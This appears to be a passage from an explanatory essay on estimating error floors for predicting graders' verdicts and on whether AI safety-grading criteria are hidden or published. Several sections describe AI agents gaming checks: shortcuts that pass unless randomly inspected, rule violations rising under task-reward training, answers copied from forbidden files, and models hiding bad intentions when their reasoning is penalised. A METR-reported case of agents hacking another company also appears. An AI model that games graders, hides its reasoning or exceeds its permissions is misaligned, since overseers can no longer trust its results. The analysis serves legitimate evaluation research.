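The true floor is unknown on real data, so the estimation methods were tested with FeeBee, which Renggli and colleagues proposed in 2021. FeeBee replaces a share ρ of the verdicts with coin flips, which must change the floor from R\* to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R\*. Suppose the best known imitator of the coding stream is wrong 19% of the time, so the original floor is between 0 and 19%. After half of the verdicts are replaced, the floor must be between 25% and 34.5%, and methods are penalized for estimates outside that range. Isotonic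 calibration was among the best methods on most datasets. On a collection of clothing photographs, its average violation was 0.002, compared with about 0.09 for a method that assumes a particular shape of distortion.

Ishida and colleagues had earlier applied soft labels to another conference, ICLR. They converted each paper's average reviewer score into a probability of acceptance and estimated error floors of 6.8% to 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. These are lower than the NeurIPS minimum of 13.3%, but the hypothetical imitator at ICLR sees the reviewers' scores, which contain much of what the NeurIPS imitator lacks. Both papers describe the ICLR figure as the inherent difficulty of judging papers, which seems wrong. The figure measures how well the scores predict the decision, so a conference that mechanically followed its reviewers' scores would have a floor of zero even if the scores were arbitrary.

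Error rates are also misleading when one verdict is rare, so in a follow-up paper Ushio and colleagues estimate the best achievable AUC instead. For two items drawn at random with pass probabilities η and η′, and an overall pass rate θ, it is

AUC\* = 1 − E[ min( η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η) ) ] / ( 2θ(1 − θ) )

For the coding stream with a 50% pass rate, this gives the 0.96 found earlier. The same calibration step works here, but the estimate becomes less reliable as one verdict gets rarer.

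### How far the estimates can differ

The choice of method matters most when there are few verdicts per item. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied GoEmotions, a set of online comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", with about 3.4 labellers per comment. For predicting whether a labeller would pick a given emotion, the simple average gave a floor of 2.7%, the same as the methods of Ishida and Ushio. One correction for the small number of labels raised the floor to 3.7%, and another raised it to 11.2%.

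Inoshita then estimated how much of a real classifier's error was irreducible. With the emotions combined into seven groups, the classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the irreducible share of that error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that something is wrong with the estimate or the data. The only conclusion that passed every check was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible.

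The low figures come from a version that first removes labellers' apparent mistakes. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how ambiguous the comments are. But an imitator of the labellers can't predict their mistakes either, and counting them raises the 38% to about 52%.

Simulations allow a stricter check. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) contains three artificial worlds, about peer review, hidden messages and company defaults. The hidden factors in each follow known rules, so the floor can be calculated exactly without fitting a model. In the peer-review world, it ranges from 3.4% to 10.9%, depending on how much influence a factor that the input never reveals has on the outcome. Anyone planning to use a floor estimator on real verdicts could first test whether it recovers these values.

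### Bounds that need no extra grading

Any imitator's error rate on fresh items is an upper bound on the floor, apart from sampling error. If an imitator gets 19% of 1,000 new verdicts wrong, the floor is very unlikely to be above 21.5%. Someone who tries fifty imitators and keeps the best should score it again on a second set of items, because the lowest of fifty error rates is partly luck. Even a crude imitator that reads only a summary of each item gives a valid upper bound, because seeing the full item cannot raise the floor.

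Showing that the unavoidable error is above zero requires two items with identical x and different verdicts, since no function of x can get both right. This method works well for short inputs, such as the nine recorded features of the emergency patients in Alur and colleagues' study, but badly for code. Coding agents often submit identical patches for the same task, but those patches are also run against the same hidden tests, so their verdicts agree whether or not anyone could have predicted them. A useful pair would need two tasks with the same description and different tests, which almost never occurs unless somebody writes the second set of tests on purpose.

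Near-duplicates don't prove anything either. If two patches differ by one character, that character might be what decides the verdict.

### Mistakes that mislead

Treating a plateau in accuracy as the unavoidable error is a common mistake, because models can stop improving while some of their error is still avoidable. Inoshita compared four fine-tuned classifiers on GoEmotions, and the best three had error rates between 38.2% and 38.8%, although one of them was considerably larger than the others. Their similar error rates may reflect shared weaknesses, since they learned from the same data, rather than a limit. Language models also made no progress on the cellular automaton rule 30, where the unavoidable error is zero.

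If z leaks into x, the verdicts look more predictable than they are. For example, an agent's record may include output from the hidden tests, or a file name may reveal which developer wrote the tests. One check is to train a predictor on incidental details alone, such as identifiers, dates and file names. If this predictor beats a constant guess, the imitator may be using information that it won't have on new tasks.

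Testing on items that the imitator saw in training has a similar effect. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately trained language models on benchmark questions, and their measured accuracy rose substantially, in some cases by more than 50%. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates label noise, meaning how often recorded preferences are reversed. It reports that the estimate is too low when made on the training comparisons, so it uses held-out comparisons instead. As a check, it also ran the estimator on data with 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels reversed at random.

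Another mistake is to compare a floor for one kind of verdict with an error rate for another. On an item with η = 0.6, the best imitator mispredicts a single grader's verdict 40% of the time, but the majority verdict of three graders only 35% of the time. The image model's error fell below the CIFAR-10 floor estimated by Ishida and colleagues, probably because the error and the floor were based on different sets of labels. When they scored the model against labels from the same people whose disagreement they had used to estimate the floor, its error was level with the floor or slightly above it. They had first suspected overfitting to the test images, but that is less likely because the model's original error also stayed below the floor on a new set of photographs.

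Finally, the floor can move as the graded model changes, so the repeated-grading experiment needs submissions from the current model. In the coding stream, the floor rose from 12% to 20%. Developers can keep both sets of hidden tests and run them on new patches at each stage of training, so they only have to write the second set, the main expense, once. With 200 patches per stage, they would know the disagreement rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to notice a large change but not a small one.

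## Which safety-grading setups rule out perfect imitation?

Perfect imitation is impossible when the verdict depends, for some items that actually occur, on something that the shared input doesn't determine and past verdicts don't reveal. Let H be the past verdicts available to the imitator, and let η(x, H) be the chance of a pass given both x and H. The error floor is above zero exactly when

P( 0 < η(X, H) < 1 ) > 0

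Information hidden from the imitator rules out perfect imitation only if it affects verdicts on requests in the stream. A secret rule about explosives does not raise the imitator's minimum error if nobody in the stream asks about explosives. But even a grader that reverses one verdict in a thousand at random rules out perfect imitation, although the reversals do not make it any safer.

The table applies the condition to common setups, assuming that the grader is otherwise consistent.

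| Setup | What is hidden | Fixed or fresh? | Recoverable from the shared input? | Floor above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests written for each task | Test inputs, and details the task leaves open | Fresh for each task | No | Yes, if some submissions pass only some of the tests that people might write |
| One safety policy that only the grader reads | The policy's text | Fixed until somebody revises it | No, but past verdicts can reveal its rulings | Not in the long run |
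| A different policy for each customer | Which rules apply | Fresh for each new customer | No | Yes, where customers' rules conflict |
| Grader reads reasoning or tool records | How the model reached its answer | Fresh for each answer | Only partly | Yes for an outsider who sees the answer alone, but usually not for the model that did the work |
| Reference answer to a maths problem | The answer | Fresh for each problem | Yes | No, if the reference is correct |
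| Reference answer about a future event | The outcome | Fresh for each event | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluator with inside access | Non-public evidence | Mostly fresh for each assessment | Only partly | Yes for the public, and probably lower for the company |
| Checks drawn at random | Which checks the grader draws | Fresh for each verdict | No | Yes, unless every possible draw gives the same verdict |

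### Held-out tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the hidden tests run the function on 30 random lists. A correct function always passes, so an imitator that recognises it as correct can predict the verdict with certainty. A function that fails on 2% of lists passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so even the best imitator is wrong about it about 45% of the time. A function that works only on the examples in the task description will almost certainly fail. Keeping the lists secret prevents a model from hard-coding the expected outputs, and it makes the verdict unpredictable only for faulty work.

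An overspecified test, such as the one for the Django date widget, gives correct work an unpredictable verdict. The error floor could be the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence of the tests' quality.

### Graders that read a written policy

Many safety graders are language models that judge a response against a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method in which a model first writes answers with the relevant policy text in its prompt and reasoning that refers to the policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the results, which teaches it what the policy requires. In the last stage, a reward model that can read the policy scores new answers. The model under training no longer has the text in its prompt, but it can recall much of the content, so it may be able to predict these scores well.

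Earlier methods hid more from the model because, according to OpenAI, they used written policies only to produce training labels. The model had to infer the rules from examples. Such a policy is hidden but fixed, so an imitator can in principle learn it from enough verdicts.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, tried to recover such criteria in readable form. They trained a language model to write rubrics, gave each rubric to a separate judging model, and rewarded rubrics that brought the judge's preferences closer to the reward model's. For a reward model trained on choices by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs of answers. The judge saw the same prompts and answers as the reward model, so the error floor was zero and the remaining disagreement must come from the rubrics or the judge.

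Rubrics trained on people's original choices instead of the reward model's scores reached about 64% accuracy. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. But if both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as the paper's other accuracy figures do, training on its scores was itself an advantage.

Even very sparse feedback can carry information about a fixed rule. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a system that learns from one-bit warnings that an action was dangerous. The system records what it learns in a written safety specification and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

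An imitator that never sees the policy has a minimum error above zero if the policy keeps changing. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a safety grader trained to predict the verdict from both the dialogue and rules that users write themselves, so an imitator that sees only the dialogue lacks one of the two inputs. Suppose a customer-service chatbot promises a refund, which 70% of companies allow and 30% forbid. The best imitator that doesn't know the company's rules predicts a pass and is wrong 30% of the time. In *RePolicy* (2026), the grader picks the relevant policy from a library that also contains unrelated policies and decoys, reads it in full and then judges an agent's record. An imitator would need access to the library as well as the record.

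A predictor that knows only roughly what a policy covers may misjudge whether an action complies with it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares safety predictors given the full policy for a task, rules extracted from training examples or, on one benchmark, only general guidance. In its example, an agent has to publish a report. The full policy might allow only an aggregate summary with personal identifiers removed, while a rule extracted from examples might require only that restricted fields be redacted. If the agent publishes individual records with those fields redacted, it satisfies the extracted rule but violates the full policy. A predictor with only the extracted rule could foresee exactly what the agent will publish and still get the verdict wrong.

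### Graders that read reasoning or tool records

Suppose two agents report the same correct average for a dataset. One calculated it, and the other copied it from a file it had no permission to open. A grader that reads the tool records passes the first and fails the second. If 10% of correct answers come from the forbidden file, and nothing in the answers shows which ones, an imitator that sees only the answers will misgrade at least 10% of the correct answers.

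The agent that opened the file knows more than an outsider when it predicts the verdict on its own work, because its context normally contains every command it ran and every reply it received. Its error floor may therefore be zero when an outsider's is 10%. The safety worry is about models that predict their own grader, and we learn little about them from a floor measured on outsiders.

Tool records can contain information the agent hasn't seen. For example, an agent may email a slide deck to a group without looking at the membership list, which includes an outside address. A grader that inspects the consequences of an action can therefore have information the agent lacks, unlike one that only rereads the agent's commands.

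BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that penalising a model for its written reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. In its account of deliberative alignment, the judge therefore scores the responses instead. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning may make it less informative to the grader.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Some evaluators of AI companies see evidence that the public can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish all of its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't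 veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls within them.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who saw all the evidence might therefore have been unable to predict the conclusions with certainty.

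The public and private versions of an earlier risk report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version had less evidence for predicting METR's view on the threshold.

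Access alone doesn't put readers at such a disadvantage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The report states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader could follow the argument without having seen the models.

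The company can usually predict the verdict better than the public because it holds most of the evidence. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Once that gap closes, the company mainly lacks knowledge of how the evaluator will weigh the evidence. Past reviews offer some guidance, but they are few, and each covers new models and evidence. For one earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

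### Checks chosen at random

A grader can also create hidden information by drawing its checks at random. Suppose a submission satisfies 15 of 20 possible checks. If the grader draws one check, the submission passes 75% of the time, so the best imitator predicts a pass and is wrong 25% of the time. If the grader draws three and the submission must satisfy all of them, the pass probability is (15 × 14 × 13)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 40%. The best imitator now predicts a fail and is wrong about 40% of the time. With ten checks, that error falls to 1.6%, so more thorough checking can make a grader easier to imitate.

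*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) studies how random checks affect a developer's incentives. In its model, an evaluator announces how it will choose benchmark tasks, a developer builds a model, and the evaluator then draws the tasks and publishes a score. The evaluator wants the model to do well at everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks.

If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any announced set, the resulting model is in some situations worse for society than the best available one. If the evaluator instead draws one task from a private set, the developer does best by maximising its average score over all the tasks it thinks might be in the set. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't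 know they aren't in the set.

The benefit depends on how closely the developer's beliefs about the tasks match the tasks' true importance. Let d be the total variation distance between the two (0 if they match, 1 if they don't overlap), and let B be the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. The proof shows that the loss to society is at most 4Bd. Since the loss can never exceed B, this guarantee is useful only when d is below one quarter.

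The secret also leaks with use. In a repeated version of the game, each round reveals k tasks, so after t rounds the developer has seen m = kt of them. If there are N tasks in all and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about their importance, the bound on the loss is

4B · m / (m + N)

With 400 tasks, this exceeds B once the developer has seen more than 133, after which it guarantees nothing. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counter the leak by repeatedly finding gaps in its coverage and adding tasks to fill them. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tasks, but rose and then fell if it did.

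### Predicting a verdict and earning one

A model can pass reliably even when it cannot predict every verdict without error. A submission that satisfies all 20 checks passes whichever ones the grader draws, and a patch that works under both versions of a hidden test passes whichever version the grader has. If the checks cover everything that matters, this is what the evaluator wants. If none of them covers some harmful behaviour, a model can behave that way and still pass every time, even if the draw is secret.

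Unpredictable checks don't necessarily stop training from favouring cheating either. Suppose honest work passes 70% of the time, while a shortcut passes unless an inspector looks, which happens at random on 20% of runs. The best imitator is wrong about 20% of the shortcuts. But the shortcut passes 80% of the time, so training on these verdicts favours it over honest work. If a pass earns one point and an ordinary fail earns nothing, deducting more than half a point for each shortcut caught would reverse this without making the inspections any more predictable.

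A model can also break rules it has been given. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the model received the applicable requirements, and automatic checks detected violations. With restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward lowered this to 25.0%. Training with a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%, and the model also did more authorised work than before training. The model had the requirements in all three cases, so the differences came from what the training rewarded.

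Because the floor is an average, an imitator can be certain about many items even when the floor is well above zero. In the coding stream, the floor is 12%, but the best imitator is certain about 700 of every 1,000 submissions. If some of those 700 were bad patches that the tests always pass, a model could submit them with no risk of failing. Ideally, harmful submissions would never pass, which would make their verdicts completely predictable. For safety, the rate at which harmful work passes therefore matters more than the average floor.

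Secrecy can also fail if a capable agent breaks into the systems that hold the criteria. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Keeping secrets takes work even when people are the only risk. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

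### The case for keeping criteria hidden

The main argument for secrecy is that no list of what matters can be complete. A developer who knows what is on the list has a reason to neglect everything else, even without cheating or seeing any test questions. Uncertainty about the list makes broad improvement more worthwhile.

A hidden measure can also show whether training on a visible one worked. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models on a visible reward in small simulated worlds and kept a separate safety score out of training. In some of these worlds, the reward left out part of what safe behaviour required. The paper attributes the gap between the two scores to that training rather than to the original model. If the safety score had been part of the reward, a high value would have been weaker evidence of safety, because the models might have learned to exploit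 flaws in it. People can see such a score, as long as it stays out of the model's training.

Some criteria are hard to publish because nobody has written them down. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* argues that judging one action is a much narrower job than writing a specification, which has to cover causes and priorities. This is its answer to the objection that someone who can recognise dangerous actions could write the safety rules. A reviewer may reliably recognise a dangerous command without being able to state a rule that covers the next one. If this reviewer had to publish criteria, the list could be easy to follow but leave out much of what the reviewer knows.

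### The case for publishing them

Published criteria are easier to learn from than verdicts alone, because a failing verdict doesn't identify the rule that the submission broke. OpenAI says that learning only from labelled examples uses data inefficiently and leads to poorly drawn boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable answers. It reports that o1, which learned the policies directly, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests. The two models differ in other ways, including how much they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the policies.

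Hidden criteria also cause errors in reward models. In the refund example, a reward model trained without the companies' rules learns to score the promise 0.7 everywhere. A chatbot trained on that score will learn to make the promise at every company, including the 30% that forbid it. Giving both models the rules would fix this, but adding more verdicts without the rules would not.

People also need to know a rule to challenge a verdict based on it. The developers whose patches failed the Pylint test would have to read the test to show that it contradicted the issue. Otherwise, they could only say that their patches seemed correct. The same applies to a company that fails a safety assessment, and to members of the public who think a company should have failed.

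Hidden criteria can be bad without even the people who use them noticing. One rubric that Sodhi and colleagues recovered gave high scores to concrete results even when they contained minor inaccuracies. Another reward model, trained on people's judgements of web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout although its buttons were broken. Developers can correct such preferences only after somebody has made them explicit.

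Results based on hidden or random checks are also harder to reproduce. If a model satisfies 75% of a large pool of checks and each evaluation draws four at random, its score typically varies by about 22 percentage points from one evaluation to the next. Drawing 100 reduces this to about 4 points but reveals the pool much faster. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said at a conference in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights. Truong and colleagues list reduced auditability and public accountability among the drawbacks of private benchmarks.

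Many evaluators could publish their standards and hide only the test cases, just as driving examiners hide only the route. Developers could then study the standards, and evaluators could justify each failure by citing the standard the model violated. Publishing the standards would give up some of the benefit of randomness, because developers would know which standards to ignore. Publishing the cases after use would let outsiders check the verdicts. The evaluator would also need a steady supply of new cases, which may be the hardest part. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public leaderboard for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.
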